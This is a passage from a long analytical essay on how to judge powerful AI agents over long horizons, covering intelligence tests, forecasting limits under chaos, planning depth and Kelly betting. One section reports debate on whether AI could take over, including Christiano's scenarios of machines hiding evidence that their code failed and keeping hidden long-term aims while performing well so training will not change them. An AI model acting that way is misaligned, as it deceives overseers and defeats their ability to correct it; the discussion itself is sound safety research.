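Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that suits agents of any ability and speed and gives a rough score whenever the tester stops it. They score agents by average reward, so they have to drop the cap on total reward. If an agent can earn at most 1 in its whole life, its average after n steps is at most 1/n, which shrinks to zero however good the agent is. Instead, they keep each reward between −1 and 1 and balance the environments so that random behaviour averages zero in the long run.

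If an agent can decide when to stop, it can raise its expected average reward without any skill. Suppose each random action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that stops as soon as its total is positive, or after three actions at the latest, has an expected average of 1/3. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by ignoring the latest rewards of an agent that stops early. If an agent takes ten actions in the first two minutes of a ten-minute session and then stops, only its first two rewards count.

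The test begins with a very simple environment and a session of one microsecond. Each new session uses a new environment and lasts 50% longer than the previous one. Good results make the next environment more complex and bad results make it simpler. When the tester stops, the agent's score is its average over all the sessions.

A slow agent can't act in the earliest sessions, so it scores zero in them. An agent that needs one second per action, for example, misses the first 35 sessions, which together last less than three seconds. If it earns 0.6 in every later session, its overall score depends heavily on when the tester stops.

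| Test stops after | Sessions completed | Slow agent's score | Score of an agent that earns 0.6 from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 50 days | 70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Constant rewards are unrealistic because the environments get harder, but the 35 zeros still stay in the average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but the effect of speed fades extremely slowly. For the zeros to make up only a tenth of the total, the test would need 350 sessions, which would take far longer than the age of the universe.

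The same clock also limits both the agent's computing time and how much of its behaviour is scored. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer a second version of their test that separates these limits by measuring sessions in steps instead of seconds. A slow and a fast agent that choose the same actions then get the same score, though the slow one takes longer to test. Which version is suitable depends on whether the definition of superintelligence includes speed.

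### Gödel agents and the horizon T

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, also make the agent act in real time. The agent and environment are both *Moore machines*, machines with a finite number of internal states, and they change state at the same moment. While the agent computes, its latest output still affects the environment.

Each agent gets a score in each environment over T steps. An agent's loss in an environment is the best score any agent in the group gets there minus its own. A *Gödel agent* is one whose largest loss in any environment is as small as possible, even if it isn't the best agent in any of them.

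Which agent is the Gödel agent can depend on T. Suppose the group contains only the steady agent and the exploring agent, and there are two environments. In the first, exploring for 80 cycles raises the reward from 0.9 to 1.0. In the second, it reveals nothing better than 0.9. When T exceeds 640, the steady agent's largest loss per cycle is 0.1 − 64/T, in the first environment, and the exploring agent's is 56/T, in the second. These losses are equal at T = 1,200, so the steady agent is the Gödel agent below that horizon and the exploring agent is above it. In the first environment alone, the switch would happen at T = 640.

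Zimmermann and colleagues consider any particular T arbitrary, so they look for a score that still makes sense as T goes to infinity. They find one for goals of avoidance, such as never going bankrupt. The probability of surviving until step T never rises as T increases and can't go below zero, so it approaches a limit, which is the probability of surviving forever.

Their example is an insurer with a starting capital of 1. It earns, say, 0.2 per month in premiums and pays a claim every two months on average, with claims averaging 0.2. The formula gives a probability of 0.5 × e^(−2.5), or about 4%, that it ever goes bankrupt, so it has about a 96% chance of staying in business forever. If claims came twice as often, they would equal the premiums on average, and bankruptcy would be certain.

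By this standard, the agent with a 98% chance of keeping its heart forever easily beats the one that is certain to lose it after 99 steps. But the standard measures only survival. An insurer that pays every claim promptly and one that fights every claim in court score the same if they are equally likely to survive. All agents also score zero if each faces an unavoidable 1% risk of destruction every year. Zimmermann and colleagues intend such goals to complement positive ones.

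### What a finished test can certify

A finite test by itself implies nothing about an agent's limiting average reward, because any finite number of early rewards does not affect the limit. Conclusions about later behaviour need an assumption that connects the later steps to the tested ones.

The mail sorter's results on a limited test are strongly connected to its long-run accuracy. If it sorts 97% of 10,000 letters correctly, its true accuracy is probably within about 0.3 percentage points of that. The estimate also applies to the next ten million letters, as long as the machine and the mix of handwriting stay the same.

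The same assumption supports much weaker conclusions about rare disasters. If a machine runs for 6,000 days without a serious failure, and each day carries the same independent risk, a tester can be 95% confident that the risk is below about one in 2,000 per day. If the risk were that high, the machine would have a 95% chance of avoiding a serious failure for only about the next 100 days.

Other risks build up over time. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated an insurer over 302 months, using the German stock market's returns from 1990 to 2015. The insurer did better at first when it held its reserves in cash rather than shares, but it then went bankrupt in month 273, whereas with shares it survived to the end. A twenty-year test would have ended before the bankruptcy. This was a single run, so it doesn't show that shares are generally safer.

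The environments in a test also limit what it can show. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave out any environment where an agent can reach a point where its actions no longer affect its rewards. This is sensible in practice, because a tester learns nothing from watching an agent that can't change its score. But it means a high score doesn't show that the agent would avoid a fatal mistake. Legg and Veness include such environments, but every trial starts afresh, so an agent that ruins one trial loses nothing in the next, and the same is true of METR's separate tasks.

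A limit on the agent's memory can make a finite test conclusive. In another simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues paired agents of up to eight states with five-state environments. Each pair has at most 40 combinations of states, and the current combination determines the next. Some combination must therefore recur within 40 steps, and the pair then repeats the same cycle forever. A judge who can see both machines' states can then calculate the agent's exact long-run average.

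This result doesn't help much with larger agents. One megabyte of memory has 2^(8,388,608) possible states, a number with about 2.5 million digits, so the guaranteed repetition may come far too late to observe. An agent needs only a 20-bit counter to behave well for a million steps and then do something else.

A judge who can examine the agent's program may be able to prove what no test could show. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a game in which an angel moves around an endless chessboard while a devil removes one square per turn. The devil can always trap an angel that moves one square at a time, like a chess king. An angel that moves up to two can escape forever, but mathematicians took 25 years to prove it. Watching the angel survive a billion moves would not have settled the question, because the devil might still have trapped it later.

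## Whether looking further ahead makes an agent more powerful

If the most powerful agents got their power from plans that take decades to produce results, a judge would have to follow them for decades to recognise that power. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that machines will get most of their power from work that produces results much sooner. They expected machines to overtake people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science within a few decades, but to have a much smaller advantage, if any, at running a company or a country.

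### Products and strategies

Barak and Edelman distinguish work by when others can judge it. A task is short-term in this sense if a judge can score it early, even if the result matters for a long time. A bridge has to last for decades, but designing one is a short-term task because engineers can test the design's stability before anyone builds it. Programs and scientific papers can also be judged on their own merits. But nobody can assess a company's strategy for the next decade with confidence until the company has carried it out.

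They are responding to the fear that an AI system with its own goals could take control of the world. They argue that this could happen only if the system were much more powerful than people who use other machines for short-term work. They imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. Both firms have excellent engineers, so the second can win only through better strategy.

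An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could check the reasoning and watch the market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that can't be explained briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through an enormous number of possible replies. The firm would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so its board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this, or that such strategies work in a world much less predictable than chess.

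Their own chess example shows how the comparison could turn out differently. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, presumably because the human partner would no longer contribute anything. Human executives might become unnecessary too if strategy rewards calculation as much as chess does.

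Products are also hard to separate from strategies. A reader of the essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman eventually turned the outline into a proof. The proof was a product that other mathematicians could check, but it depended on a long-term bet on Hamilton's outline.

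### The test scores of leaders

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence that long-term decisions depend less on information processing. The average score is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
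| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. They think companies are unlikely to all be making the same expensive mistake in choosing executives.

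The table is weaker evidence than it appears. The army's scale stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could have averaged three above. Doctors, unlike executives, also have to pass exams that test much the same abilities as the army's test. And an occupation's average score doesn't measure how much a higher score helps within that occupation. Measuring that would require comparing the results of executives with different scores. The table offers only a hint that higher scores do help executives, since chief executives of larger companies have higher average scores.

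Even a perfect study of executives would cover only the range of human ability. Barak and Edelman argue that the result extends to machines. In computing, once a system passes a certain threshold, it can carry out any computation and is then limited by its total resources, not by the complexity of its parts. They think humanity passed a similar threshold long ago and has since advanced by combining people and tools. But two computers that can carry out the same computations may differ a millionfold in speed, which matters whenever there is a deadline.

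### How far a forecast can reach

The claim about chaos doesn't depend on Swedish executives. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the present with an error δ, the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest that its user can tolerate. This happens at

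t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

Because the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurements extend it only slowly. If errors double every two days (λ ≈ 0.35 per day), measurements a thousand times more precise add only about 20 days to the forecast, and measurements a million times more precise add about 40. Adding a whole year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

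*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple rule in which a position x changes every second to x² − 1.9. With a starting error of one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, the forecast is good for 49 seconds. A starting error a million times smaller extends it to 74 seconds, which implies that errors double about every 1.25 seconds. At that rate, the formula gives a limit of about 153 seconds for an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly the smallest physically meaningful distance. The experiment gives about 154 seconds, 3.14 times the original 49.

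Real systems can be even harder to predict. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports that weather researchers expect local forecasts never to reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the measurements become. A fixed limit like this can arise if small errors grow faster than large ones. For example, if halving the initial error adds two days to the forecast and each further halving adds half as much as the last, all the improvements together add only four days.

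The researcher Jeffrey Heninger argues that, because of chaos, even a superintelligence couldn't do some tasks much better than people. For example, weather simulations that look more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local climate. No intelligence can avoid this limit on prediction entirely, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurements and chaos can quickly magnify the remaining uncertainty.

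Heninger allows that some features of the distant future may be predictable. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next March may still know roughly how many wet days March will have. In some systems, though, even these statistics change unpredictably. Heninger also thinks chaos in the brain may make parts of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over a long time. It isn't yet known how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

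### Forecasting world events

Even if there is a limit on forecasting, people may not be close to it. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The organisers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for someone who always says 50%. At the end of the first year, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. A year later, the superforecasters scored 0.07, the same as someone who always gave an 81% probability to the outcome that occurred.

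Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. If errors about world politics doubled every month, predicting 200 days further ahead would normally require information roughly a hundred times more precise. But most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects, and many split only a few hours a day among a large number of questions. They must have made better use of information available to everyone.

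Sotala thinks machines could go further. People who imagine how a situation will develop usually keep track of about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. Even a few well-chosen causes can be enough for a good prediction. Sotala describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. His main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised.

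This is good evidence that people's forecasts could be better at a range of several months, but it doesn't extend to decades. Sotala notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead. A machine could therefore predict next year's events far better than people do without being any better at predicting those of 2050.

Learning to make long-term decisions is also hard because experts become good at a task when they get quick and clear feedback, which long-term decisions rarely provide. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but an executive who makes ten-year plans may see only three or four results in a whole career. Barak and Edelman describe a similar problem for machines that learn from rewards. If every step carries a 10% chance of reaching a dead end, random attempts at a ten-step task succeed 35% of the time, but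 attempts at a hundred-step task succeed only about once in 38,000 tries. Chess programs can get out of a dead end by returning to an earlier position and trying a different move, but nobody can do that with a real company.

### Steering and correcting

An agent can sometimes get the future it wants without predicting it. When someone balances a broom upright on one hand, errors grow exponentially, and the broom would fall within a second or two if the hand stopped moving. Nobody can predict how the broom will lean a minute from now, but a person who keeps watching it and moving their hand can keep it upright until their arm tires.

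Fresh measurements make this possible. If errors double every two days but an agent measures again every day, its error grows by a factor of only about 1.4 between measurements, even if the agent has been running for a century. Similarly, the planner in *HaM-World* makes a new plan from a new observation after every step, so it never needs accurate predictions 20 steps ahead. Planners of this kind rely on predictions only about 3 to 12 steps ahead.

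People also cope with unpredictable events that they can't control. A city that can't forecast storms a month in advance can still build drains, and a company that can't forecast demand can keep cash in reserve. These preparations help in many possible futures, so people can make them without knowing which one will happen. Wealth and technology can also keep growing for decades even though nobody can predict next year's markets.

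This reply exposes a gap in the argument from chaos, because chaos limits forecasts but doesn't directly limit results. Barak and Edelman could answer that the useful responses are simple rules, such as keeping reserves, which people can follow as well as machines can. That would be true of some decisions, but success with the broom depends on how quickly and accurately the agent reacts, and a machine could be much better at both.

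An agent can correct its mistakes only while it can influence the system. If it loses contact, it loses control about as fast as its forecasts become inaccurate. A rival who also watches and reacts may undo whatever the agent does. Some mistakes also can't be corrected later, so a government choosing where to bury nuclear waste for 100,000 years depends on long-range prediction in a way that a shopkeeper ordering next week's stock does not.

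### Where long-term aims could come from

Barak and Edelman also expect machines with short-term training to keep short-term goals. Their example is a system that learns to write code and gets a separate reward for each piece that passes its tests. If the system later writes the tests too, it could increase its total reward by writing one faulty test, failing it and then passing every later task easily. They think it won't, because its training rewarded success on each task, not the total over many tasks. Similarly, GPT-3 learned to predict one word at a time. It could make its later predictions easier by repeating the same word endlessly, but it doesn't.

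Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Barak and Edelman's argument addresses only one way in which machines could acquire long-term aims: developers might deliberately train them to plan for the long term because such plans are useful. Christiano described two other ways, neither of which requires machines to be better than people at long-term planning.

Training could lengthen machines' goal horizon even when developers want only good work on short tasks. Machines may cheat on these tasks, for example by hiding evidence that their code has failed, and developers who discover the cheating weeks later may train them not to do it. This training could make the machines honest, but it could also make them care about whether anyone will ever find out.

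On the other route, a machine acquires a long-term aim by chance during training. It then has a reason to do well on every short task, because poor results would lead the training process to change its aim. Very different long-term aims would produce the same good behaviour, so the training process couldn't distinguish them from each other or from a simple wish to do each task well. Christiano considered this speculative but plausible. Barak and Edelman answer that a takeover would require such aims to arise consistently across powerful systems, and they see no reason to expect that from short-term training.

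Both of Christiano's routes concern a machine's goals rather than its capabilities. A machine with long-term goals might be dangerous without being any better at tasks than one whose goals end with the current job. If he is right, someone assessing a machine's safety would need to know how far ahead its goals extend, which its results on short tasks wouldn't reveal. That is a reason to examine long-term behaviour, but it doesn't make long-term performance part of the definition of superintelligence.

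### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program can search through possible moves and replies, and it can estimate how good a position is without searching further. An agent in any other environment can do the same if it has a *value estimate*, a guess at the total discounted reward it can still collect from each situation by acting as well as possible.

Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. The agent plans h steps ahead, uses the estimate to judge the situations it reaches, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. If its planning is otherwise perfect, then compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

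2γ^h × ε/(1−γ).

- ε is the largest error in the estimate. In chess, this might be the difference between a position that is really won and one that the program considers level.
- γ^h is the weight of a reward h steps away. The agent uses its estimate only at the end of its plan, so the error counts for less the further ahead it plans. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same effect in AlphaZero, where each level of search shrinks the error by a factor of γ.
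- The 2 is there because the estimate may be too high for a bad move and too low for a good one.
- 1/(1−γ) is the sum of 1 + γ + γ² and so on. It allows for the agent making a similar mistake at every later step.

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can collect a discounted total of at most 20. The limits on its loss are then as follows.

| Steps planned ahead | Maximum loss if ε = 1 | Maximum loss if ε = 0.1 |
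|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The first two limits for ε = 1 are above 20, so they guarantee nothing. These limits are worst cases, and a real agent may do much better. The table also shows that an accurate estimate can replace a deep search. Making the estimate ten times as accurate lowers the maximum loss as much as planning 45 more steps ahead. If the estimate is perfect, the loss is zero even for an agent that plans only one step ahead.

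Programmers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the number of moves to checkmate in tables. In some of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves. A program with the tables can play even these wins perfectly by looking one move ahead and choosing the move that leaves the shortest path to checkmate, because the programmers did the long calculation when they built the tables.

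No such table exists for a full board, so searching helps a great deal. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that AlphaZero plays much better when it looks ahead than when it relies only on its neural network, even after extensive training.

The benefit of searching further shrinks, though. In an experiment for *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 middlegame positions. The experiment compared these choices with the three best moves Stockfish found after examining about 17 billion positions, which took roughly four hours. Stockfish was just as likely to choose one of those three moves after examining 8 million positions as after examining a billion. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

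A small difference on each move can still decide a game. The same work estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games. Over 40 moves, that player makes an average of two better choices. An agent can therefore see diminishing returns on a single decision and still gain a large advantage over a long series of them, which weakens the argument that slow gains in forecasting imply small gains in power.

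### When a shorter plan is better

A chess program has an exact model of what every move does, but an agent that has to learn how its environment behaves may do better with a shorter planning horizon than the one used to judge it, as in *POMRL*. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues had already explained why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). When the model is exact, they accept the usual view that a shorter horizon saves computing time but produces worse plans.

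A long plan magnifies errors in an agent's model. If each step of a 20-step plan succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 12% of the time. An agent that has seen only a few trials might estimate 95% for each step and so expect the plan to succeed 36% of the time, three times the true rate. For a one-step plan, the same mistake would only raise its estimate from 90% to 95%.

Choosing among many plans makes this worse. With four possible actions at each step, there are 64 three-step plans but more than a million ten-step plans. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks excellent only because of errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues use learning theory to explain why a short horizon helps. The same problem arises when someone fits a very flexible curve to a few data points, and a shorter horizon limits how closely the agent's plan can fit chance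 patterns in its data.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses agents that have errors in both the model and the value estimate. In an example with invented numbers, the value estimate causes a loss of 4 × 0.95^h, as in the bound above with ε = 0.1, and errors in the model add a fixed loss for every step of planning. Planning further ahead therefore reduces the loss from the value estimate but increases the loss from the model.

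| Steps planned ahead | Total loss if the model adds 0.02 per step | Total loss if the model adds 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 45 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The agent should plan about 45 steps ahead with the better model but only about 14 with the worse one, although the judge's standard is the same in both cases. More data lengthens the best horizon, and *POMRL* reports that it also lengthens when the agent gives more weight to correct knowledge it already has about its environment. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that short horizons may be especially useful when an agent can't see everything that matters.

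A short plan can also be good enough when the model is accurate. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified features of an environment's rewards and dynamics that limit how much an agent loses by planning less far ahead. For instance, if an agent's actions have no effect after ten steps, it gains nothing by planning further ahead than that.

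Turnpike theorems show that a long enough plan begins like an endless one, and sometimes an agent can prove that its own plan is long enough. *How long is long enough?* (2024), which studies energy storage, calls a planning period a *forecast horizon* if the first decisions of a plan for that period are right whatever prices follow. For example, if electricity will be so cheap tomorrow night that the owner of a battery will want the battery empty by then whatever happens later, prices after tomorrow night can't affect today's decisions. A plan that ends tomorrow night is then as good for making today's decisions as one that lasts forever.

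A superior agent may plan further ahead because it has a better model, or less far ahead because it has better judgement. Planning depth alone is therefore a poor measure of power, and agents can be judged by their long-run results without requiring them to make long plans.

### Judging power where the future is unclear

Forecasting shows how a long evaluation horizon can hide a difference in ability. Suppose a person measures a chaotic system with an error one hundredth of what the forecast's user can tolerate, and a machine measures it a thousand times more accurately. If errors double every two days, the person's forecasts are useful for about 13 days and the machine's for about 33. Both are reliable in a test five days ahead, but neither is better than a guess based on past averages in a test 60 days ahead. The machine is much better only in tests between 13 and 33 days ahead.

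The machine's failure at 60 days shouldn't count against it if nobody could do better. Yudkowsky's definition already makes a similar exception for tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can't beat a careful human.

Steering has to be tested differently, by letting a system run. A machine that controls a power grid might predict demand only a few hours ahead and still keep the power on for fifty years. Its predictions on any one day wouldn't show how well it recovers from its own mistakes. But if the grid goes through its usual range of faults and weather in two years, two years of operation can reveal most of what fifty years would.

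Barak and Edelman's argument, if correct, undermines the claim that power lies mainly in long-range strategy, which is one reason for judging powerful agents by the long run. The replies to them re-establish that lasting results matter, but not that distant forecasts or very deep plans do. A long trial is still necessary where harm builds up slowly or a decision can't be undone, as with the nuclear waste, though the people who choose the site will have to judge the plan by what they can check before they bury anything.

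## What repeated bets show about success in the long run

Luck makes short tests unreliable. A reckless investor can outperform a good one for a year, but over a long series of choices the luck should average out and the better strategy should win. A well-known argument for maximizing expected utility relies on this idea, as does the claim that agents who neglect the long run will lose their resources to agents who don't. Repeated betting is a good test of both because mathematicians can prove which strategies perform better.

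### The argument from averages

An outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers it. An action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 4.

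On any one day, leaving the umbrella at home still has a 40% chance of turning out better. Over ten days with independent weather, always leaving it has a 17% chance of giving the higher total, and over a hundred days the chance is under 2%. By the law of large numbers, given enough independent repetitions of the same choice, the average utility per choice will almost certainly be very close to the expected utility.

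But people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and no two of these choices are alike. The law of large numbers can still apply to different kinds of choices if they are independent and none has much higher stakes than the rest. It doesn't ensure that many good minor decisions will make up for one bad major decision, such as whom to marry.

Choices also affect one another. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a patient's first course of antibiotics fails, which makes the next course more likely to fail too. The value of gains doesn't simply add up either, since for most people $10 million is not worth ten times as much as $1 million. Even when all the assumptions hold, a long run of bad luck is possible.

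Repetition also increases how much an agent can lose. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that someone who risks $100 a hundred times could lose $10,000. If each bet is a fair coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, the chance of losing money overall falls from 1 in 2 for one bet to about 1 in 2,300 for a hundred. But a person close to starvation might still refuse the hundred bets, because any loss would be a disaster.

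Maximizing expected value can make failure nearly certain. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, a philosopher's blog post, describes an agent who follows this rule and is practically certain to end up with £0. The post suggests that the argument from averages might still work in normal cases, which could then give an agent reason to use the same rule in all other cases.

### A bet that wins 60% of the time

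Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet repeatedly on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. The bet pays even money, so a $10 stake returns $20 on heads and nothing on tails.

If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet and reaches $619 after ten. But a single loss leaves her with nothing. Her expected wealth is this high only because she has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of winning all ten bets and ending with $102,400.

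Now suppose she always stakes a fraction f of whatever she has. A win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series she wins about 60% of her bets, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per bet by about

G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, which is what the law of large numbers needs. G is largest where its slope is zero:

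0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f),

which gives f = 0.2. For any favourable even-money bet, the fraction that maximizes growth is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Gamblers call it the *Kelly fraction*.

| Stake | Expected wealth after 10 bets | Median after 10 bets | Expected wealth after 100 bets | Median after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | $5,050 | $749 |
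| 40% | $216 | $98 | $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | $8.3 billion | $0 |

The Kelly stake raises expected wealth by only 4% per bet, but it gives the highest median wealth. If she stakes more than about 39% of her money on each bet, it will eventually shrink towards zero, even though every bet is in her favour.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

The fraction comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else gets them. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything and doubles his money each time. If it is right only 60% of the time, he is in the same position as the gambler with the coin. Kelly proved that the best possible growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. This rate is about 0.03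 if the wire is right 60% of the time, 0.53 if it is right 90% of the time, and 1 if it is always right.

He then compared two gamblers who play forever. The one who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability 1, eventually "get ahead and stay ahead" of one who stakes any other fraction. This is a strong form of overtaking because it concerns the gamblers' actual wealth, not only their expected wealth. But a gambler who stakes everything has the higher expected wealth after any number of bets. Someone who judges performance over an unlimited future must therefore still choose whether to compare expected results or almost certain ones.

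Kelly compared only gamblers who never vary their stakes. The statistician Leo Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), extended the result to rivals who change their strategy from bet to bet. A rival's expected growth in log wealth may fall short of the Kelly bettor's at each bet. If these shortfalls add up to infinity, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's tends to zero. If their sum is finite, the rival's strategy is essentially the same as Kelly's, and the ratio converges to a positive number.

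Suppose a cautious gambler stakes 10% of her money on each of her first 100 bets and 20% from then on, while the Kelly bettor always stakes 20%. The ratio of their fortunes never changes after bet 100, so if she is ahead at that point, which has a probability of about 30%, she stays ahead forever. Breiman also showed how to convert a shortfall in growth into time. Because of her early caution, she needs about 25 more bets on average than the Kelly bettor to reach any very large fortune.

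If she stakes 10% forever, the Kelly bettor will almost surely overtake her for good, but this can take a long time.

| Bets | Chance that the 20% bettor is ahead of the 10% bettor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | over 99.999% |

Someone who makes one such bet a year would need about a thousand years to be 94% sure of being ahead.

### Samuelson's objection

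In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Samuelson (2011, reprinting a 1971 paper) granted that the Kelly strategy makes it "virtually certain" that an investor will have more money at the end of a long sequence, but he denied that this makes it the best strategy for every investor, however long the sequence. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he again conceded that someone who maximizes the logarithm of wealth will beat him with odds that approach certainty, but wrote that he has his own tastes for risk.

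Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes three investors whom Samuelson proposed in letters to him. Their utilities for wealth w are √w for Tom, log w for Dick and −1/w for Harriet. Each would choose a different stake on the 60% coin. The table shows multiples of their starting money. Its last two columns give the guaranteed result that each investor would consider as good as making 100 bets.

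| Investor | Best stake | Median after 100 bets | Guaranteed equivalent, own stake | Guaranteed equivalent, Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 38.5% | 1.1 | 50.5 | 19.8 |
| Dick | 20% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Harriet | 10.1% | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Tom will probably end up far behind Dick, but he prefers his own stake because he cares more about a small chance of an enormous fortune. Harriet cares more about the small chance of losing nearly everything. Each Kelly bet multiplies her expected utility by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, leaving it unchanged. By her own standard, a million Kelly bets are therefore no better than none, even though they would almost certainly make her rich.

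More bets don't bring the three closer together. If Tom starts with one unit of money, his expected utility after n bets at a fixed stake is the nth power of his expected utility after one bet, so the stake that is best for one bet is also best for a million.

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) prove in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that over a long period, an investor like Tom or Harriet behaves like a Kelly bettor with distorted beliefs. (This Samuelson is Larry Samuelson.) A Kelly bettor would stake Tom's 38.5% if heads came up 69% of the time, and Harriet's 10.1% if it came up 55% of the time. In a thousand tosses of the real coin, the chance of 69% heads or more is roughly one in a billion. Tom knows this, but the fortune he would make in that case is so large that it dominates his expected utility. Eden and colleagues don't say whether investors ought to reason this way, though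 they note that one philosopher uses the word "fanatics" for people who do so for the sake of enormous rewards.

They also find that such investors would not give up any of their growth rate to learn in advance how often each outcome will occur. For example, if Dick knew how many of his bets would win, but not which ones, and had to keep his stake constant, his typical wealth would rise by a factor of about 1.65. That factor is about the same for a hundred bets as for a million, so it adds nothing to his growth rate in the limit. A judge who looked only at long-run growth would therefore give him no credit for this foresight.

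Ziemba, who has used Kelly strategies himself, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He illustrates the danger with a simulation in which an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. In 1,000 runs, the Kelly strategy had a median result of $17,269 and ended with more than $100,000 in 166 runs. But it lost money in about 13% of the runs, and the worst run ended with $18. Staking half as much gave a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145.

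Ziemba also reports that the economist Harry Markowitz thought it reasonable to say one portfolio does better than another in the long run if it is sure to pull ahead at some point and stay ahead forever, though this doesn't mean that a person with a finite life should buy it. Markowitz traced the dispute to what investors value. Samuelson is right if they value their final wealth in the same way however long the game lasts, but the Kelly strategy is best in the limit if they value the growth rate they achieve. Which of these an investor should care about can't be determined mathematically.

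### Averages over people and averages over time

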